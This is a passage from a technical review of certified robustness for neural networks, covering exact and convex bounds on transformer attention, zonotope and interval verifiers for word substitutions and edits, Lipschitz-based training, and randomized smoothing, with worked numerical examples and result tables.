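For example, suppose the query token has a score of 0 and a value of 0. A second token has two candidates, one with score 1 and value 1, the other with score 0 and value 2. A third also has two, one with score 0 and value −1, the other with score −1 and value −2. At λ = 0.5, the largest terms are −0.5, 1.5 and −0.92. Their sum is 0.08, so the output can exceed 0.5. At λ = 0.6, the sum is −0.16, so the output cannot reach 0.6. Repeatedly halving the interval gives 0.534, the largest output among the four possible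 inputs. The search also finds the input that produces this output, which uses the second candidate for both tokens. The same calculation therefore gives both an exact certificate and the strongest possible attack.

Thirty halvings narrow the interval by a factor of about a billion. The method also works for continuous sets. If a key varies in a box, its possible pairs of score and value fill a polygon, and if it varies in an ellipsoid, they fill an ellipse. In both cases, checking a few points on the boundary is enough to find the maximum.

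### Twenty words with nine candidates each

If every token comes from a list, the query can vary too, because the verifier can fix each candidate query in turn. This case matters for text because word-substitution sets have this form.

A sentence of 20 tokens with nine candidates each, counting the original word, has about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ versions, far too many to check one by one. With one candidate fixed as the query, the other 19 tokens have 19 × 9 = 171 candidate scores and the query token has one score with itself, which makes 172. The nine possible queries therefore have 1,548 scores in total. Thirty halvings per query require about 46,000 evaluations of a single term, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

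This result does not extend to a whole transformer because the root-finding argument requires each token to vary independently of the others. That holds in the first layer, where a token's vector depends only on its own word and position. The first layer's attention mixes the tokens, so replacing one word can change all 20 vectors that the second layer receives. In principle, each of those vectors can take 1.2 × 10¹⁹ values, and choosing a value for one restricts the choices for the others.

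Even the first layer has several heads, and their worst cases may occur with different words. Adding up the heads' worst cases gives a sound bound on their combined output, but the bound may not be exact. In the second layer, a verifier could enclose the vectors in boxes and treat them as independent, but the query would then vary continuously along with the keys, and Ataei proved that case NP-hard.

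### A certificate whose error shrinks with the square of the radius

When queries and keys vary together in continuous regions, Ataei computes an upper bound on the worst case instead of its exact value. He also proves how fast the bound's error shrinks as the regions get smaller, a guarantee that earlier verifiers of attention lack.

Computing the exact worst case is useful because simpler bounds can be loose. One such bound uses the possible range of each attention weight and the highest possible value of each key, then chooses the weights within those ranges that give the largest output. Suppose one key has a score of t/2 and a value of −2t, where t is between −0.1 and 0.1, and a second key has a score of 0 and a value of −1. Increasing t raises the first key's attention weight but lowers its value. The output ranges from −0.590 at t = 0.1 to −0.415 at t = −0.1. The simpler bound gives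 a maximum of −0.385 because it combines the first key's value at t = −0.1 with its attention weight at t = 0.1.

The error of 0.030 is about 17% of the output's range. If t can move by only 0.01, the output's range is much smaller, but the error is still about 15% of it. Ataei calls such a certificate *first-order* because its error shrinks only in proportion to the radius, as the output's range does.

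His better certificate keeps track of how the attention weights and values move together:

1. It introduces a new variable for every product of two varying quantities, such as an attention weight and the movement of its key. The scores and the output are linear in these new variables.
2. It arranges the variables in a matrix and requires the matrix to be *positive semidefinite*. This means that the variables must behave like averages over a collection of points, with no negative variances.
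3. It bounds each attention weight using the weight's logarithm t. The weight must be at least exp(t), a condition that solvers can handle exactly through a shape called the *exponential cone*. It must also lie below a straight line drawn between the endpoints of the exponential curve.
4. A solver maximises the output under these constraints. The problem is convex, so the solver can't get stuck at a local maximum. Every real input satisfies the constraints, so the result is a valid upper bound.

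Two bounds explain the size of the error. In a positive semidefinite matrix, the variable for a product can differ from the actual product only by a covariance, which is at most the product of two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is at most proportional to the radius, so this bound shrinks with the square of the radius. When the logarithm of an attention weight varies over an interval of width w, the straight line exceeds the exponential curve by at most w²/8 times the largest weight. That is 0.5% of the largest weight for w = 0.2 and 0.125% for w = 0.1.

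Halving a small radius therefore cuts the error to about a quarter but the output's range only to about half, so the error becomes a smaller share of the range. In the two-key example, the new certificate gives the exact worst case. Ataei constructs a head for which the error shrinks no faster than the square of the radius, so no analysis of this relaxation could prove a faster rate for all heads.

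In practice, a solver returns an approximate answer, which may be slightly too low. In a preliminary run, the solver's value fell below an achievable value on 230 of 60,154 problems. Ataei therefore corrects each answer using a bound that remains valid when the solver has not quite finished, and adds an allowance for rounding. Many papers on transformer verification omit this sensible precaution.

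### GPT-2, one head at a time

Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. The perturbations applied to the token vectors after layer normalisation, which are the heads' input. Every vector, including the query token's, could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed share of the vector's length. The certificate bounded each head's output along the direction of its original output.

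At a relative radius of 0.002, the bound was within 10% of the output's range in all 720 combinations of head and prompt. At 0.01, it was that close in only 37% of cases. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the smaller radius was tested only at the fifth token and the larger one also at the ninth and thirteenth, where the head attends to more tokens. At the fifth token alone, the median error at 0.01 was 9.8% of the range, so about half of those cases were within 10%.

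The table compares the certificate with two forms of linear bound propagation at the fifth token. CROWN is a standard version, used here with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. α-CROWN also optimises the slopes of its linear bounds. The figures are median errors as a share of the output's range, measured against the worst input a search found.

| Relative radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
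|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.002 | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.005 | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons. In the half that held the query fixed, root-finding also gave the exact worst case. Compared with that exact value, the certificate's median error was 0.4% of the range at a radius of 0.002 and 4.8% at 0.02.

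Ataei says bound propagation is loose because it treats operations separately. Suppose a network computes x² + y², where (x, y) can move within a distance ρ of zero. The true maximum is ρ², but bounding each square separately gives 2ρ². Layer normalisation also adds up squares when it computes a variance. In GPT-2 small, where vectors have length 768, bounding one coordinate at a time overestimates this part of the calculation by a factor of 767. Optimising the slopes cannot remove this kind of excess, and in Ataei's experiments further optimisation of α-CROWN made almost no difference.

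The extra precision requires much more computation. CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds per case, while the conic certificate took a median of 22 seconds at the fifth token and 382 seconds at the thirteenth. The certificate's matrix grows with every token, so this form of the method is impractical for long texts. Ataei proposes a sparser version that keeps the theoretical guarantee but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

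The result is also of little use for judging robustness to rewording. Ataei does not compare his radii with the distances between words, but replacing a word with a synonym would surely move its vector by much more than 1% of its length. Each certificate covers only one head, so 144 of them together do not certify GPT-2 as a whole. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and the theorems still need independent checking, though the code and the exact worst cases are public.

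### Replacing the softmax

Another way to get exact answers is to change the attention mechanism. *Sparsemax* is an alternative to the softmax that subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

aⱼ = max(0, sⱼ − τ)

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from each score and sets negative results to zero, choosing τ so that the weights add up to one. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the threshold is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while softmax would give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As long as the same keys have positive weights, the weights are linear functions of the scores. A solver can therefore use yes-or-no variables to record which keys have positive weights and handle each combination with ordinary algebra. This approach is called *mixed-integer programming*, and it cannot represent the exponentials in softmax exactly.

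Liao, Cheng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming in 2023 to find the exact worst case for transformers with sparsemax attention, according to Ataei. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe the programs as quadratically constrained, which makes sense because sparsemax attention still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values.

Sparsemax doesn't remove the worst-case hardness either. With two keys whose scores are s and 0, the first weight is (1 + s)/2 for any s between −1 and 1. This weight rises with s, as the softmax weight does, so the maximum-cut construction also works for sparsemax. This supports Ataei's view that the exact problem is hard because of the product. With sparsemax, the problem can be stated exactly for a solver, but solving it may still take an impractical amount of time.

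### Replacing the attention head

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, goes further and removes the product of queries and keys. He wants to verify a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that performs one task while the rest of the network is switched off. One of his tasks is choosing the closing quotation mark, single or double, that matches the opening one.

In a model with about 8,000 parameters, Somani could give such circuits directly to a solver. The solver proved four properties over 128 possible inputs per task:

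- The circuit always makes the same choice as a simple reference rule.
- Removing any one of its connections changes at least one answer.
- Changing irrelevant content does not change the answer.
- The answer survives any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final vector.

At the size of GPT-2 small, the products of queries and keys made this direct approach intractable. Somani had already trained a model of that size with sparsemax attention and a piecewise linear activation function. He then removed layer normalisation with some further training, which raised the loss on ordinary text only from 3.197 to 3.206. He also replaced two attention heads with short programs that compute where to attend from the identities and positions of the tokens, without queries or keys. After he retrained the parts that read from and write to these heads, one of the heads turned out to be unnecessary.

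The remaining circuit has three connections, which lead from the embeddings through the first layer's feed-forward part to the other program head, and from there to the output. For any prompt, the program's choice is fixed and the rest of the calculation reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions. Somani verified all four properties on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds.

The property about irrelevant content is semantic, since the text inside the quotation marks can change while the correct closing mark stays the same. But the proof of this property covers only the listed prompts, and Somani admits that running the circuit on all of them would be enough to check its answers. The robustness proof covers a continuous region, but the perturbation enters after the attention head has run, so the proof doesn't bound attention over a set of inputs.

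The verified circuit is also not one that Somani found in the original network. When he searched for existing circuits, the best small one for quotation marks failed on one of 512 new prompts. A similar circuit for brackets was correct on all 512 only when it kept all 144 heads. The original network did not depend much on the two heads he replaced. With both switched off, it still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

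## Certifying transformers against word substitutions and edits

A proof about one attention head does not tell anyone whether a film review keeps its label when somebody rewords it. For that, a verifier has to follow a whole word-substitution set from the first layer to the class scores:

1. List the allowed synonyms of each word.
2. Enclose the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a region.
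3. Carry all the regions through the layers together, using bounds that contain every possible output.
4. Check that the lower bound on the margin is positive.

Suppose a classifier represents "good" by the vector (0.6, 0.3), "decent" by (0.45, 0.2) and "great" by (0.75, 0.5). A box of half-width 0.2 around "good" contains all three vectors. The small network from the start of this report computes u = x₁ + x₂ and w = x₁ − x₂ and has the margin ReLU(u) − ReLU(w). Its margins for "good", "decent" and "great" are 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, so neither substitution changes the label.

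When only one word can change, it makes sense to test each synonym directly. Regions are worth using only when a sentence has too many versions to test. However, interval arithmetic is too imprecise even for this one box, where it gave a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin.

### How a zonotope keeps track of shared uncertainty

A *zonotope* is a region described by a centre and a list of symbols, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1:

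c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q

Here c is the centre, the β's are the symbols, and each vector g gives the direction and distance that its symbol moves the point. A box is a zonotope with one symbol per coordinate. The tilted boxes that Casadio and colleagues drew around rewordings are also zonotopes.

The box around "good" becomes x₁ = 0.6 + 0.2β₁ and x₂ = 0.3 + 0.2β₂. A linear layer only adds and scales, so it turns one zonotope exactly into another:

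u = 0.9 + 0.2β₁ + 0.2β₂
w = 0.3 + 0.2β₁ − 0.2β₂

Since u is always positive, ReLU leaves it alone. But w ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, where ReLU has a bend. On that range ReLU(w) always lies between 0.875w and 0.875w + 0.0875, and the verifier writes this band with a new symbol β₃:

ReLU(w) = 0.875w + 0.04375 + 0.04375β₃

Subtracting this from u gives a margin of about 0.594 + 0.025β₁ + 0.375β₂ − 0.044β₃. Most of β₁ cancels because it appears in both u and w. The minimum of this expression is 0.15, which is positive, so the verifier has certified the box and therefore all three words. The margin's true minimum over the box is 0.2.

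Attention needs products, and zonotopes handle those in a similar way. In the earlier example of a query coordinate x = 1 + t and a key coordinate y = 2 − t, with t between −0.5 and 0.5, writing t as 0.5β gives

xy = 2 + 0.5β − 0.25β²

The first two terms already have the right form. The last term lies between −0.25 and 0, so the verifier replaces it with −0.125 + 0.125β′, where β′ is a new variable between −1 and 1. The product then lies between 1.25 and 2.5. The true range is 1.25 to 2.25, and interval arithmetic gave 0.75 to 3.75.

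Shared symbols help most in the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores. Suppose two scores are 2 + 0.5β and 1 + 0.5β, because a change in the query raises both together. Their difference is always 1, so the first attention weight stays at about 0.731. A verifier that tracked only the two intervals would have to allow any weight from 0.5 to 0.881. After the subtraction, the verifier bounds the exponential and the reciprocal each with a sloping band and a new symbol, as it did for ReLU.

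The analysis starts with one symbol for each coordinate of each word's vector, so twenty words with vectors of length 8 need 160 symbols, even though the number of possible sentences is the product of the number of choices for each word. Each nonlinear operation adds more symbols, so a deep network accumulates many of them, and merging some to save memory makes the bounds looser.

DeepT (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced zonotopes to transformer verification. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) describes it as extending the verifier of Shi and colleagues, which could vary at most two words, to longer sentences in which every word varies. Later researchers have found tighter bounds, particularly for the softmax, but the basic method is still in use.

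### A salary predictor that barely sees gender

Chen and colleagues use zonotopes to certify small text classifiers with up to ten transformer layers. An ordinary embedding may place synonyms far apart, so the team trains the embedding first. For two words at distance d, the training penalty is αd if the words should count as equivalent, which pulls them together, and max(0, m − d) if they should not, which pushes them apart until their distance is at least m. The team then freezes the embedding and trains the rest of the model.

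Their main task uses records from the 1994 US census, rewritten as sentences such as "sex is female, marital status is Divorced". The model predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the verifier tries to prove that swapping gendered words does not change the prediction. It puts a box of half-width ε around every word in a sentence, searches for the largest ε it can certify, and compares this with δ, the largest distance from "male" or "female" to any of their 50 nearest neighbours. If ε is at least δ, the boxes contain all those neighbours and the sentence counts as certified.

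They applied the same procedure to a classifier of toxic comments, with neighbours of common insults in place of gendered words.

| Task | Layers | Accuracy | Certified sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Salary | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Toxic comments | 3 | 95% | 50% |

Each model's certified rate is a share of 50 sentences. The paper describes these sentences as held-out in one place and as drawn from the training set in another. A certified sentence keeps its predicted label, but that label may be wrong.

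Increasing the model from eight layers to ten cut the certified rate from 90% to 12% at the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues say the larger model may be harder to verify or may really be unfair, and their method cannot distinguish between the two. I suspect loose bounds account for much of the drop, because the eight-layer model's certificates were already close to the limit. Four of its five failures had a certified half-width between 0.00028 and the required 0.0003.

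That threshold also shows that most of the robustness comes from the embedding. The embedding's coordinates run from about −1.7 to 1.7, so 0.0003 is less than a ten-thousandth of the range. Pre-training has made "male" and "female" almost the same vector, so the transformer receives hardly any information about which word was in the sentence. Without this pre-training, the two words were 0.758 apart and the verifier certified no sentences.

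This makes one of the paper's arguments doubtful. Models trained without any gender information were only 82% to 83% accurate, and the team concludes that gender can play a legitimate role in the prediction. But the certified model provably ignores the difference between "male" and "female" in nine sentences out of ten, so that difference is very unlikely to account for five or six points of accuracy. Other differences in training are a likelier cause. The certificate also doesn't rule out bias that comes through occupation or another attribute correlated with gender, which is the same objection the team raises to simply deleting gender from the data.

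The toxicity certificates have a worse problem with their specification. The 50 nearest neighbours of an insult are not necessarily its synonyms, and the paper's list of toxic terms includes "gay", whose neighbours include insults and fragments of words. A proof over such a set can guarantee the wrong property, such as that a comment stays "toxic" when someone replaces an insult with "gay".

Training on altered sentences helped here as well. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues used an embedding under which none of the toxicity sentences could be certified. When they added three synonym-substituted copies of each toxic comment to the training data, the certified rate rose from 0% to 44%, and accuracy stayed at 91%.

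### When an edit changes the length

All of this assumes that the change doesn't shift the position of any token. Inserting a word at the start of a sentence shifts every token after it, and so does replacing "movie" with "motion picture". Even a one-word synonym can do this, because the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep a common word whole and break a rare one into three pieces. Chen and colleagues give "azzhole" as a disguised spelling that a certified filter would be sure to catch. I doubt it, because the tokeniser probably breaks that spelling into several tokens, and the boxes cover only the exchange of one token for another.

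A transformer adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so deleting a word changes the input vectors of the words after it. In "to the movie", "the" enters the model as t₂ + p₂, its own embedding plus the vector for position two. Deleting "to" changes this to t₂ + p₁. A verifier that reused t₂ + p₂ after the deletion would compute bounds for the wrong input.

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2024) fixes this with a system called ARC-Tran, which stores token and position vectors separately and computes tⱼ + pᵢ for every original word j that can end up at position i. The perturbation set is defined by a list of rules, each with a limit on how often it may apply. For example, one rule might delete "to" or "the" at most once, and another might replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" at most once. These two rules give nine strings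 for the phrase "to the movie", including the original.

The limits on replacements cause a second difficulty. Take the two-word sentence "A B", where "a" can replace "A" and "b" can replace "B", but only one replacement is allowed, so the permitted changes are "a B" and "A b". If a verifier encloses the possible keys at each position in an interval, the first interval covers both "A" and "a" and the second covers both "B" and "b". Together, the intervals also include the forbidden sentence "a b". With longer sentences and more rules, the verifier tries to certify a set far larger than the set of permitted sentences.

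An earlier system, ARC, avoids this for recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and carry along a summary of what they have read. ARC bounds that summary separately for each combination of words read and edits used. Attention appears to have no such summary, because the last token looks back at all the earlier ones. ARC-Tran works because, for a given query, attention can in fact proceed word by word. With scores sᵢ, values vᵢ and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), start from g₁ = s₁ and f₁ = v₁ and compute

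fᵢ = fᵢ₋₁ + (vᵢ − fᵢ₋₁) · σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁)
gᵢ = log( exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(sᵢ) )

The quantity f is a running average of the values, in which each new word gets its share of the weight and the earlier words keep the rest. After the last word, f is the head's output. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 with values 1, 0 and −1, f goes from 1 to 0.731 and then to 0.575, the same output that the ordinary softmax formula gave.

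ARC-Tran bounds f and g with intervals, which it tightens by also writing fᵢ as vᵢ + (fᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ) · σ(gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ). This formula has the same value as the original but gives a different interval. Suppose the old average lies between 0 and 1, the new value is 0, and the new word's share is between 0.2 and 0.4. The original formula gives a range from −0.4 to 1, while the rewritten one gives a range from 0 to 0.8. Both ranges are valid, so the verifier keeps only their overlap.

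The experiment used a *decoder*, a transformer in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in GPT models. It had one layer with two heads and classified film reviews from the SST2 dataset. The perturbation set allowed up to two duplicated words and up to two synonym substitutions. This was few enough changes for Zhang and colleagues to also test every combination. All figures are shares of the test set.

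| Training | Accuracy | Certified | Correct on every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.90% | 9.06% | 63.32% |
| Altered sentences added | 80.51% | 8.95% | 67.33% |
| Attacked sentences added | 79.79% | 14.22% | 71.22% |
| ARC-Tran's bounds used in training | 79.19% | 64.80% | 72.71% |

Training with the bounds raised the share of reviews on which the model was actually robust by about 9 percentage points, and the share certified as robust by about 56. The verifier failed to certify most of the reviews on which the ordinary model was robust. The training mainly made the model easier to verify, with almost no loss of accuracy.

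ARC-Tran proves a property of a very simple transformer. The model has no layer normalisation, and the equivalence with a recurrent network holds for a single layer. The method allows deletions in principle, but the experiment did not include them. Working word by word loses the parallel computation that makes transformers fast on graphics processors.

### Certificates for single-letter edits

A typing error can add, drop or change a letter anywhere in a text, so it can also change the text's length. The *Levenshtein distance* is the edit distance counted in single characters. Boxes are useless for bounding the set of texts that such errors can produce. If any letter can change, the box at every position has to contain the whole alphabet, so the boxes together contain every text of that length.

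In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) bound how much one edit can change the margin, without using a region. If this bound is G and the margin is m, the label is safe for up to m/G edits, rounded down. For example, with a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, two edits cannot flip the label because they lower the margin by at most 2.

To find G, they need a distance that also works inside the network, where the letters have become vectors. Their distance measures a replacement by how far apart the two vectors are, and an insertion or deletion by the length of the vector. Each layer can stretch this distance by at most a factor determined by its weights, and multiplying these factors gives G. During training, they divide each layer by its factor, which keeps G at 1 or below.

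Their method, LipsLev, covers *convolutional* networks, which slide a filter along the text. The networks tested had one convolutional layer and took individual characters as input. For each dataset, the table shows the version with the highest certified rate at one edit. The rates are shares of 1,000 test texts, or of 50 for the fake-news articles, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Robust to one edit (all variants tried) | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
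|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

A text from the tested datasets can have tens of thousands of one-edit variants, up to 85,686 in AG-News. Checking every variant took an average of 29 seconds per AG-News text, while computing the certificate took about a hundredth of a second. For one edit, I would still check every variant when the answer matters, because doing so gives the exact result. For two edits, the longest texts have billions of variants, so only the certificate is practical.

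The speed comes with a large loss of accuracy. In a separate test on SST-2, a classifier trained in the ordinary way was 87.2% accurate but had no certified reviews. Its G was 129, so even a comfortable margin was too small to guarantee the prediction against one edit. Forcing G down to 1 certified only 7.2% of reviews and lowered accuracy to 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

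Abad Rocamora and colleagues state that the method does not cover transformers and give three reasons. First, changing a single letter can alter how the tokeniser splits a word, and nobody has bounded that effect. Second, transformers that read characters directly perform poorly on tasks like these. Third, self-attention has no finite G over all possible inputs, because the score multiplies a query by a key, so a change in one vector alters the score more when the other vector is longer. Bounds near a given input exist for images, but extending them to insertions and deletions is an open problem.

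### Bounding how fast the output can change

Related work bounds slopes with respect to the embedding instead of the letters. Bouri and Saoud bound the effect of input coordinate j on output i by Mᵢⱼ, as described earlier, and add the sum of these bounds to the training loss, so the model learns to classify while keeping its slopes small. They derive the bounds for convolutional networks, for the recurrent LSTM and for S4, a newer kind of sequence model, but not for transformers. They report 84.3% certified robust accuracy on IMDB, about 16.7% more than interval bound propagation. For the LSTM, the formula bounds a single step, so a guarantee for a whole review has to combine the bounds from hundreds of steps.

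A follow-up, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bounds how quickly the slopes themselves can change. If Tᵢⱼₖ limits the second derivatives, their guarantee is that output i moves by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

when each input coordinate j moves by δⱼ. The inequality is true, but it is weaker than the one it builds on. M already bounds the slope everywhere in the input region, so the first sum is a valid limit without any help, and the second sum can only make it larger.

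The function F(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1 is a simple example. Its slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, and its second derivative is 2. If x moves from 0 to 0.5, F changes by 0.25. The first sum alone allows a change of 1, and adding the second sum raises this to 1.25. A second-order bound would be tighter than the first sum alone if it used the slope at the starting point, which is 0 here, instead of the largest slope in the range. It would then give exactly 0.25.

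S-GBT reports 90.7% certified robust accuracy on a dataset of Yahoo texts, about 23.4% better than the earlier method. If the certificates rest on the inequality as stated, this gain has to come from the extra penalty's effect on the model during training, and penalising curvature may well make a network easier to certify. Like the earlier method, S-GBT has formulas only for LSTMs and convolutional networks.

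The same group turned to transformers in *ART* (Attention-Regularized Transformer; Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026). ART bounds how much each coordinate of an attention layer's output can change with each coordinate of its input, and adds the sum of these bounds to the training loss. This requires little extra computation. An epoch on IMDB took 4.52 minutes, compared with 4.48 for ordinary training and 45.56 for training on attacked examples.

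The text experiments tested the pre-trained model BERT-base against attacks that replace or misspell words. One of these attacks, TextFooler, swaps important words for synonyms until the model's prediction changes. The figures are accuracies on 1,000 test texts per dataset.

| Dataset and training | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
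| IMDB, ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| QNLI, ordinary | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| QNLI, ART | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The large improvements show that the transformer is more robust, but they are improvements in accuracy under attack rather than in certified rates. The paper's inequality validly bounds the output of one attention layer. Certifying BERT's label would require combining such bounds across 12 layers and including the feed-forward parts and the layer normalisation.

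One of the paper's measurements on a vision transformer suggests how the training works. The sum of the sensitivity bounds at one layer fell from 833 to 0.04. If that is right, the layer's attention output barely responds to small changes in its input, and information must be reaching later layers another way, presumably through the residual connection, which passes the layer's input along unchanged. Some of the robustness may therefore come from the model hardly using attention at that layer.

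### How small the verified models are

Chen and colleagues left BERT out of their experiments because verifying it was intractable. Their own ten-layer model is almost as deep as BERT-base, but its vectors have length 8, compared with 768 for BERT-base. Attention in a standard layer uses four square matrices, one each for queries, keys, values and the output, so a model with L layers and vectors of length d has about 4Ld² attention weights.

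| Model | Layers | Vector length | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary model of Chen and colleagues | 10 | 8 | about 2,600 |
| Deepest SST model in the *GaLileo* tests | 12 | 128 | about 790,000 |
| BERT-base (2018) | 12 | 768 | about 28 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 96 | 12,288 | about 58 billion |

The *GaLileo* model is the largest text transformer discussed here for which a deterministic verifier has bounded the whole network. The region certified around a word with the linear bounds of Shi and colleagues very probably contained no other word. GPT-3, which is six years old, is more than 70,000 times as large by this count.

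BERT may be a better comparison than GPT-3 for a filter that only has to recognise toxic comments or medical questions. A model of BERT's size can do that job and has only about 36 times as many attention weights as the *GaLileo* model. But certified radii shrink so quickly with depth that a faster computer alone would not give useful certificates for BERT.

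## Certificates obtained by random sampling

*Randomized smoothing* takes a majority vote over a model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of an input. Because it uses only the model's outputs, it avoids the bounds that restrict relaxations to small transformers and can certify any classifier that can be run often enough.

### How a majority vote gets a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image. They call the original network the *base classifier*. The *smoothed classifier* returns the class that the base classifier gives most often to the noisy copies. If the top class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the majority stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

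R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least 0.9, so every other class has a probability of at most 0.1. The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

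The formula needs no information about the network because it assumes the worst case. Moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the vote for "cat" falls fastest if the base classifier's decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the movement. Even then, "cat" keeps at least 75% of the vote after a movement of 0.3, and drops to 50% only at 0.64. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

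The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. The base classifier may misclassify some images inside the ball, possibly even the original photograph, as long as it classifies enough of the noisy copies correctly. Deploying the base classifier alone therefore gives no guarantee. Deploying the smoothed classifier means running the base classifier many times for each answer. With 100 noisy copies, an answer on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

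Cohen and colleagues used a 50-layer network to certify 49% of 500 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, which took 110 seconds per photograph. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy to 67%. With four times as much noise, they certified 12% at a radius of 3, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

These radii, like the other ℓ2 radii above, are far too small to cover semantic changes. Even a radius of 3 covers a uniform brightening of only about two grey levels.

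### Moving the noise from the pixels to the transformation

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adds the noise to the parameter of the change rather than to the pixels. For brightness, this means brightening or darkening each copy of the photograph by a random amount. If an attacker has already brightened the photograph by b, a further random change of ε brightens the original by b + ε in total. The attack therefore only shifts the noise, and the Gaussian formula applies with b in place of a distance between images. With noise of standard deviation 0.4 and a 90% vote, the certificate covers every brightness change up to 0.4 × 1.28 = 0.51, about half the full range.

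The argument requires that two changes in a row equal one change of the same kind, a property Li and colleagues call *resolvable*. Their brightness formula has this property only because it leaves out clipping. A pixel of 0.8 brightened by 0.4 becomes 1.2 in the formula but 1 in a stored photograph, and darkening the stored pixel by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.8. Their certificate therefore does not strictly cover stored photographs with clipped highlights.

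Rotation is not resolvable either, because interpolation makes two rotations of 15° differ slightly from one of 30°. Here the method goes back to pixel noise:

1. Choose many angles within the range, such as 556 for a CIFAR-10 image.
2. Prove a limit on how far any rotated image in the range can lie from the nearest chosen one.
3. Add pixel noise to the image at each chosen angle and compute the radius R.
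4. If R is larger than the limit at every angle, and the majority is the correct class each time, the balls cover the whole curve of rotated images.

The table gives all results as shares of 500 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns show accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

| Change | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
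| Brightness and contrast ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Shift up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness, the certificate is nearly exact. For scaling, the ordinary model did better under attack than the smoothed one, so the noise hurt performance more than the attack it was meant to resist. Certification took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per photograph. Even so, this work, from around 2021, used full-size photographs, while the deterministic bounds described earlier certified 18 of 100 small pictures for rotations of only 5°.

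### Replacing words at random

Gaussian noise can be added to word embeddings but not to words themselves, so *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words at random instead. Each word has a pool of up to 100 related words, and each random copy of the sentence draws every word from its pool. The smoothed classifier returns the majority prediction over these copies.

Suppose an attacker replaces "good" with "decent", and the two words' pools share 90 of their 100 words. Nine times out of ten, a word drawn at random from the pool for "decent" could equally have been drawn from the pool for "good". With three such substitutions, the shared proportion is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the probability of any class can change by at most 1 − 0.729 = 0.271. The top class might lose that much and its rival gain as much, so a lead of more than 0.542 is safe. A vote of 80% to 20%, which is a lead of 0.6, is therefore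 certified against three substitutions but not against four, which require a lead of more than 0.688.

Random sampling works on BERT, which deterministic verifiers cannot handle. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of the IMDB film reviews they tested, even when every word could be replaced at once. An attack on ordinary BERT cut its accuracy from 91% to 20.1%.

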